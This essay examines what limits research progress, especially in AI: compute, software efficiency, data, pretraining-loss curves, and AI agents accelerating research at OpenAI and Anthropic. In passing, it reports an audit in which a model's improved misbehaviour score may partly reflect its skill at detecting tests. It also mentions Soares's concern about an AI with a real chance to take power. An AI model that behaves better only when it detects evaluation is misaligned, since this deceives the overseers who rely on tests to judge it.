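Researchers in all three fields have argued that sponsors gave them too little money or gave up too soon. If lack of money was the main obstacle, well-funded efforts should have done much better than poorly funded ones, and progress should have slowed when budgets fell.

A shortage of money probably explains only part of fusion's slow progress. In 1976 US officials drew up a plan with several possible budgets. They thought the largest could lead to a demonstration reactor by about 1990, and that the smallest would never lead to one. By the 1990s actual spending was below even the smallest. Tokamak records stopped rising at about that time, and physicists already knew that they needed a bigger machine, so more money would probably have brought one sooner. But the builders of the first stellarators did not know why their plasma escaped, and more money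 would not have given them the explanation. The National Ignition Facility had its funding and a finished machine in 2009, but still reached its target ten years late.

Cummings, the economist Dana Goldman and colleagues estimated that private companies spent about $42.5 billion on clinical development for Alzheimer's between 1995 and 2021. In an earlier study, Cummings and colleagues counted only 108 Alzheimer's trials under way in early 2014, against 1,438 for cancer. But cancer drugs succeeded 19% of the time, and companies invest where drugs work, so the small number of Alzheimer's trials may be a result of failure as much as a cause. More money would have helped most if companies had spent it testing different assumptions.

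The failures of early AI are the hardest to blame on a lack of money. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, a dollar buys about 10 million times as much computing after 35 years, roughly the time between Harpy and the first voice assistant on Apple's phones. No plausible increase in the speech programme's budget could have made up that difference. More money might have paid for larger collections of recorded speech, but the computers of the time could not have made much use of them.

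There is a stronger case against sponsors who stopped early. The methods behind Dragon and Harpy became the basis of commercial speech recognition, and it would have been wrong to write off laser fusion in 2012. Long pauses are also common in technologies that later improve. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) found 18 plateaus in 11 series of technical records, lasting 21 years on average. A researcher identified the plateaus by eye, and several had not ended when the data did, so they provide little evidence about the chance that any one plateau will end.

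Supporters of almost any failed programme can say that it needed more time, so the claim is useful only if they can name a result that would change their minds. Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis have come closer to doing this than most. They say that treatment has to start earlier, and Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) reports that a trial of donanemab in people without symptoms is under way. If the drug clears participants' amyloid but they become ill just as early as people on placebo, it will be much harder to blame the earlier failures on timing.

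## Is AI progress limited by ideas, engineering or computing power?

The AI programmes of the 1970s and 1980s lacked learning methods, data and computing power. Today's developers have all three, but they disagree about which one limits progress.

### Training compute, software progress and pretraining loss

Chatbots run on large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The second stage, post-training, makes the model useful. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software rewards successful attempts.

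Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. For pretraining, researchers usually estimate it as

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms, data or training methods. If a certain test score takes 10²⁵ calculations one year and 10²⁴ the next, software has improved tenfold. Researchers combine the two quantities as

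effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

On this measure, software that is ten times better is worth as much as ten times the computing power.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Researchers calculate it by averaging −ln(probability) over all the tokens in the text, using the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Some companies call this log-perplexity. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

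### Sutton, Sutskever and Soares

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for computing power in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on the general methods of search and learning later overtook theirs because they could use more and more computing power. In speech recognition, the programs that overtook them used hidden Markov models.

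Sutton was writing about decades in which computing became vastly cheaper. His argument does not imply that chips are the main limit on progress in any particular year, and researchers still had to find learning methods that improve with scale.

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could get reliable gains by adding data and computing power. He thought that text for pretraining was running out and that another hundredfold increase in scale would not transform the models, so the field was returning to research, with much bigger computers. He noted that the experiments behind the Transformer, the network design used in today's language models, each used no more than 64 chips. Sutskever had an interest in this view, since his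 company had far less computing power than its main rivals.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, was more concerned with what developers don't understand. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) wrote that early AI researchers wanted a theory of how thinking works and failed to find one. Their successors train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, which he thought was probably still the fastest way to get more powerful systems. In his view, the lack of a science of minds holds back alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but does not hold back AI's capabilities.

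He gave three reasons for pessimism. Research that explains how a model works will probably help people make it more powerful before it helps them align it. Without a mature theory, officials cannot tell real solutions from fake ones. And people will have to rely on a theory the first time an AI has a real chance to take power, when laboratory tests may not be a good guide.

One reader replied to Soares that this was an odd idea of science. The Wright brothers worked out how to control an aircraft as their gliders improved, and AI developers could likewise learn about alignment by building and testing. But the Wrights could measure lift directly, and it is much harder to measure what a model is trying to do. For example, Anthropic audited four models that it had post-trained at about the same time. The misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, according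 to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the largest model was also the best at detecting when it was being tested, so part of the improvement may not be real.

### How fast is software improving?

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho guessed that software progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Published estimates for pretraining ranged more widely, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

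Researchers mostly make these estimates in one of two ways. Some pick a test score and record how much compute the most efficient model needed to reach it each year, which often leaves them with only a handful of models. Others use data from many AI models to fit a statistical relationship between compute, date and capability. Ho, who had used the second method, conceded that it wrongly assumed every company had equally good software at any given time. One critic calculated that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of his estimate. Both methods also miss most of the progress in post-training, because companies publish little about it.

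Ho had another reason to doubt his own guess. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown 10-fold each year, DeepSeek's developers should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern Transformer and an older kind of network, the LSTM, at several sizes. As Ho reports, the Transformer reached the same loss with 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, and with 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continues to 10²³, the Transformer would need over 20,000 times less compute. Most of the total efficiency gain came from two changes that help more at larger scales: the switch to Transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between parameters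 and tokens, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it. Everything else they examined added little. Over the whole period, efficiency at the largest scale improved by a factor of 2.23 a year. This estimate depends on a very long extrapolation, because none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ calculations.

This result means that "software progress" depends partly on computing power. Suppose the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A company that adopted it in 2018 and changed nothing but the size of its models until 2025 would appear to have improved its software tenfold, though the gain would have come from using more computing power on an old idea.

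The size of this distortion depends on how long the researcher waits between measurements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the old software would have needed 10²⁶ calculations to match the new model, the software appears to have become 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new software to train a model with only 10²⁵ calculations, the old software might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5 times. An annual comparison therefore exaggerates the gain only moderately, while a comparison across a thousandfold increase in compute could exaggerate it a great deal.

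### Better data or better algorithms?

The other likely explanation for fast software progress is better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ calculations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, the newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

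The two kinds of improvement worked almost independently, so their combined gain was about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. The 2019 text was a small collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 researchers started with the whole public web and trained separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

The experiments were about ten million times smaller than a run of 10²⁶ calculations, and Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds at that size. Choosing text carefully matters more for a small model, which has limited capacity, than for a large one, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Filtering a large model's text too strictly would also force its developers to repeat the same pages many times, which works less well. Patel and Han also think compute savings understate the value of better recipes, because the recipes' main contribution was to make very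 large training runs possible. They did not test synthetic data (text written by other models), although developers now use a lot of it.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the core learning algorithms have improved even less than these figures suggest. Excluding the Transformer, he estimates a gain of less than 10 times between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. He attributes up to 3 times to mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), less than 1.5 times to five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2 times to everything they left out.

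Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be an improvement of about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects that Amodei counted some gains twice by including work that only lets a company use new chips properly.

As a check, Byrnes took nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. It costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of

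6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning for the hardware) × 8 (data) = 600.

He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he wrote quickly and has no experience of training language models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho | All training, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| Amodei | Algorithms and efficiency, as of 2025 | About 4 times |
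| Gundlach and colleagues | Design and training changes, extrapolated to large scale | 2.2 times |
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes, at small scale | 1.9 times |
| Byrnes | Core algorithms after the Transformer | Up to 1.3 times |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different things. Estimates that count more of the gains from data, post-training and running at large scale tend to be higher. So if software is improving as fast as Ho thinks, new core algorithms are probably a small part of the reason.

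### Do the best models need the most computing power?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + effects of period, developer and model.

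By this formula, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. They concluded that compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. Improvements that all developers shared had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute between early 2023 and late 2024. That is fast, but the compute used for the best model in their data grew almost 5,000-fold.

Know-how mattered more at lower levels of performance. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Small developers would need 61 times as much compute to match the most efficient developer. Even after adjusting for developer and date, a model near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

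The 80% to 90% figure does not prove that compute was the binding constraint. An input that grew 5,000-fold will explain more of the change than one that grew 7.5-fold, even if the second was harder to increase. The measured growth in compute also depends on the starting point. The best early model in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was stronger and by most estimates used far more compute. The growth would be much smaller if measured from GPT-4.

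Developments since March 2025 also fit the result badly. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train, and many took far fewer. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability and said a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ calculations in a single run.

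Kaplan nevertheless called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore be limited by its total supply of chips even when the size of its final training run is no longer a constraint. Mertens and colleagues measured only the size of the final training run.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

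On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding AI progress generally, and that companies should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

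Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of 13 of the models. The analysis fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve. The table gives some of both companies' figures, as reported by 机器之心, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

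| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's best internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

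The two companies' losses are not comparable with each other, and Anthropic tested its own models at more favourable settings than OpenAI's. Within each company's models, though, the table shows that loss leaves out much of what affects their scores. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points more, because OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap from 19 downloadable models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. So about half the progress came from outside pretraining, though the leading companies' unpublished models may differ.

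The sharp bend in OpenAI's curve could be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used little test text and may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov's downloadable models gave much the same result on code and ordinary text, which weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is real.

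### Why did loss start to fall faster?

The curve could have bent because OpenAI found new ideas, repaired its engineering, used more computing power or got help from AI.

New ideas are the hardest to assess, because OpenAI did not publish its methods along with its losses. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that the company did not think it had already begun. If new ideas caused most of the fall, Sutskever was right that the field needed research more than scale.

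The forum user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that METR had left out the most ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI fixed an engineering problem with pretraining. Many people believed that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. GPT-6.2 seems to have followed five or six months later. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more larger runs after solving the problem. gw treated this as the default explanation but didn't claim to have proved it.

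It fits the shape of the curve well. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped sharply. If the same improvement had arrived evenly between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, loss would have fallen by about 0.04 a year, which is roughly double METR's earlier rate and a quarter of its later one. Anyone who projects the later rate forward may therefore be assuming that gains from clearing a backlog will continue at the same pace.

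OpenAI's software could have kept improving during the flat years, because a company can use better software to build a cheaper model with the same loss. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Until late 2025 it also made large gains through reinforcement learning. So a problem with pretraining may have limited improvements in its models' loss for years while limiting the capability of its products much less.

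Computing power alone would have had to grow a great deal. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found that loss fell roughly in proportion to

compute^(−0.05),

so that each doubling of compute cut it by about 3.4%. If the same rule applied to OpenAI's code, going from 0.904 to 0.761 would take about five doublings, or some 30 times as much effective compute. That would be a very large increase in chips for a single year, but three times the compute and ten times better software would give the same result. The calculation is rough, because the exponent differs between kinds of text, but it suggests that more chips were not the whole cause.

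The last explanation is that AI systems were already speeding up the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the extra labour from AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress by November. Doubling the pace would not by itself produce a sevenfold change.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* questions even the doubling. Capability scores began rising about twice as fast at OpenAI in 2024, before AI agents could help much, but at Anthropic only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Epoch AI found that several changes coincided with faster progress, including longer reasoning and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so it is hard to credit any one of them. This is a good reason not to read too much into capability scores, but it does not explain the fall in pretraining loss, which developers measure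 before reinforcement learning begins.

Anthropic's progress also sped up, but only about twofold. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026 and by about 0.043 a year from then until November. OpenAI's failed attempts at scaling cannot have caused Anthropic's speedup. It is likely that both companies benefited from something they had in common, such as better data or help from AI, and that OpenAI also had a backlog to clear. This is a guess, because there are so few models and only one new curve to compare.

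### Data and scaling as both ideas and engineering

Even if gw is right, the bend in OpenAI's curve does not show whether ideas or engineering had been missing. The "two years of research" presumably included new ideas, but they could not lower a large model's loss until somebody got a large training run to work.

Much of the most valuable work is equally hard to classify. The Chinchilla correction is a rule about how many tokens to use for each parameter. It counts as scientific understanding in that it can predict training runs nobody has tried, but researchers found it by measurement and use it to plan production. Finding it also took computing power. Byrnes suggests that it took until 2022 partly because the error it corrected hardly mattered in small models, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs. More theorists might not have found it much sooner without more chips.

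Work on training data also combines science and engineering. A researcher who trains a program to pick out useful web pages forms a hypothesis about what models learn from, tests it by training models on the chosen pages, and ends up with a filter that can process the whole web. The Wright brothers used their wind tunnel in much the same way. In this kind of work, the number of experiments a team can run may matter more than whether its members are scientists or engineers.

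Chips and engineering can also depend on each other so closely that it makes little sense to ask which one is limiting progress. In an example from Byrnes, a company runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. When it buys more, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the chips run at 40% until its engineers fix the problem. If the company bought 50% more chips, this slowdown would cancel the entire gain.

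## Does running more AI research in parallel make it faster?

Adding researchers, like adding chips, can speed up research less than a company expects, because the new researchers repeat one another's experiments, wait for one another's results and compete for the same computers. AI companies can now add labour much faster than they can hire people, because software agents write code and run experiments alongside the staff. How much this speeds up research depends on how much each extra agent contributes when many work at once, and on whether there are enough chips to test what they produce.

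### The stepping-on-toes effect

Economists often describe research with the equation

research output = a × researchers^λ,

where a is a constant and λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ were 1, ten times as many researchers would produce ten times as much. If it is lower, output per person falls as more people work at once, which is the stepping-on-toes effect. Ten times as many researchers then produce 5.6 times as much if λ is 0.75, and only 3.2 times as much if it is 0.5. To get ten times the output, a company would need about 22 times as many researchers in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

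Nobody has a good measurement of λ for AI research. Davidson has guessed that the labour going into it grew about 100-fold over a decade, but that effective labour grew only about tenfold because the average recruit was less able and people got in one another's way. Those figures correspond to a λ of 0.5.

The loss must also vary from task to task. A team can divide the work almost perfectly when it is comparing a hundred settings for the same small training run, but not when it is trying to find out why a large run keeps crashing, because each test then depends on the result of the last one.

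Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares making researchers ten times faster to a time warp in which each one lives through ten days for every day outside. This helps far more than hiring ten times as many researchers, because each researcher can finish one idea before choosing the next and has no extra people to coordinate with. So AI avoids the stepping-on-toes effect when it makes individuals faster, but not when it adds more agents working side by side.

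### Can labour replace computing power?

Even a very fast researcher needs chips to test ideas. Extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips if they design better experiments or learn more from small ones. But if every good idea needs a large test run, adding researchers only adds to the ideas waiting to be tested, and computing power is the bottleneck.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula, with both inputs measured relative to today's amounts and equally important today, is

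research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of labour × compute. The table shows how output changes when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| σ | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 times | 32 times |
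| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit |

Unless σ is zero, its value only moderately changes the effect of a tenfold increase in labour, but it greatly changes forecasts of what millions of AI researchers would do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using changes in each company's mix of chips and staff as relative prices changed. They got 2.58 when they used total research compute as the input, which means that labour can easily replace compute. They got −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, when they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that labour can hardly replace such experiments.

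The answer changed because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies spent more and more on compute relative to staff. They seem to be buying more of what had become cheap if compute is priced by the calculation, but paying more for something they couldn't do without if it is priced by the experiment.

Whitfill and Wu preferred the second version and cautiously concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. They had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption nearly fixes the number of frontier experiments, so it could badly distort the second estimate.

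Davidson accepts one strong objection to the version of the bottleneck argument that uses total compute. The ratio of compute to labour has changed by several orders of magnitude, so if the two were poor substitutes, one of them would already be a hard limit. He therefore thinks ρ in that version is probably above −0.2. The objection is weaker against the version that uses frontier experiments, because companies can probably run no more of those now than they could ten years ago.

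Davidson also considered an imaginary company with OpenAI's chips and a staff who think ten times more slowly. If the frontier-experiments version were right, more chips would not help this company, because its staff could not keep up with the chips they already had. But the company could surely use extra chips to run automated searches, or to run every experiment at full size. He called this probably the strongest argument against that version, though not a decisive one.

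The time experiments take also limits how much running research in parallel can speed it up. If a training run lasts a month, adding researchers doesn't shorten it. Davidson expects this to slow research somewhat, but he doubts it sets a ceiling, because no other science has reached a point where more research effort was useless.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides some direct evidence that chips are scarce inside the company. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto those chips, making up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had experiments waiting, although these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

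### Agents at OpenAI

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000.

A day of an agent's work was less useful than a day of a person's. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. If agents' days had been as useful as people's, OpenAI would have had about four times as much research labour as before. By the equation above, its output would then have roughly doubled with a λ of 0.5, or almost tripled with a λ of 0.75, provided there were enough chips.

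Experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

In November, the company published a second post under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents were now completing 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

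*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these results with forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks. At a success rate of 80%, the forecasts implied that agents could handle tasks 33 times as long as those they actually handled at OpenAI. This is a good reason not to assume that agents can already run projects alone, but it has less bearing on how much they help a researcher who supervises them.

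Uneven ability limits the total gain. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code, and agents make that part eight times faster. (Anthropic has reported an eightfold increase in the code its staff merged, though more code is not the same as faster work.) The old week's work now takes

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.56

of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the agents wrote code instantly, the speed-up would only be twofold. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

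The best-controlled measurement comes from a small trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares two models rather than AI with no AI, and it comes from a single task where success is easy to measure by timing the script.

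### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on models, chips and staffing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

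The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times Anthropic's pace of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The drop may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

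METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Taking 1.9 as the total, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. A separate paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already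 past an early warning threshold.

The public figures put Anthropic close to its threshold but not clearly past it, because an estimate of 1.9 with a lower bound of 1.5 is too imprecise to show whether the true figure is above 2. Cotra's reading therefore depends partly on trusting METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders can't see.

Cotra also calculated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Overall progress comes from software and training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple for overall progress to double. If software used to contribute two-thirds, its progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times. She then assumed that σ is 1, so that output grows with the square root of labour, and squared the range to get a labour increase of four to nine times. Because faster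 progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, she suggested that the labour increase now needed might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which seems to agree with Cotra's calculation. But METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly because people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that it did.

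Her result is very sensitive to the compute bottleneck. If σ were 0.71 instead of 1, tripling software progress would take about 22 times the labour, not nine. If σ were zero, no amount of labour would be enough. So if METR is right that AI labour caused most of the acceleration, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is probably too low, at least for now. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed that analysis too.

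### The case for reinforcement learning

The main rival explanation, raised by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic got a one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. The earlier boost shows up in figures for the whole industry. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI separately calculated that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

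nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration was really OpenAI's, since OpenAI pulled ahead and so set the record that everyone else was chasing. If coding agents had later given Anthropic a further boost on top of the one from reinforcement learning, its models should have sped up twice, not once.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, but it claims that AI had become the main reason for the faster pace by October 2026. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because a new training method could raise the pace just once, while help from AI should keep increasing as the agents improve.

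So far the public data fit either account. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched it quite well. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored about seven points above its best public one. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted that the gap between two earlier versions of Opus was about the same, and a commenter calculated that it was on trend. There was no sign of further acceleration, but a few weeks is too short to expect any.

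The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss doesn't settle whether parallel AI research is faster either, since gw can attribute it to human research that had accumulated over two years.

### Four thousand mathematics problems

Parallel work by AI has been most productive where checking is cheap. In October 2026 OpenAI published the results of giving an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, as Mowshowitz describes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The company reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, a rate of

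372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3%,

or about one in eleven. This was not parallel search in the strict sense, because solving one problem did not make the others unnecessary. But OpenAI didn't need any particular problem solved. It was in the position of Scherer's dart thrower, who gains from whichever darts land well.

A company can accept failure on ten problems out of eleven if failures are cheap to produce and cheap to recognise. The average cost of a success is

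(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ success rate.

Suppose an attempt costs $100. If a computer can check each attempt for $1, each success costs about $1,100. If checking each attempt takes $5,000 of an expert's time, each success costs about $55,000, almost all of it for checking.

The check also has to be reliable. Suppose every failed attempt produces something that looks like a proof, and the check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. It would accept 372 good results and 181 bad ones, so about a third of the accepted results would be wrong. If half of the attempts succeeded, only about one in twenty accepted results would be wrong.

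Proof-checking languages such as Lean nearly eliminate this problem, because a computer verifies every step. OpenAI had only partly solved it. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with code in such a language. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error.

Some AI research is almost as easy to check. Anyone can time a training script, as METR did in its trial. But testing a new training method takes computing time on chips, the results are noisy, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. OpenAI could score its agents' work only on tasks where it could find out what had happened.

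If AI agents proposed 4,000 changes to a training method and 9.3% of them were good, a company would still have to find the good ones. Small-scale tests that wrongly passed 5% of the bad ideas would send about 181 of them on to expensive trials along with the good ones. Companies may therefore gain more from better small-scale tests than from more ideas.

### Do AI companies explore different routes?

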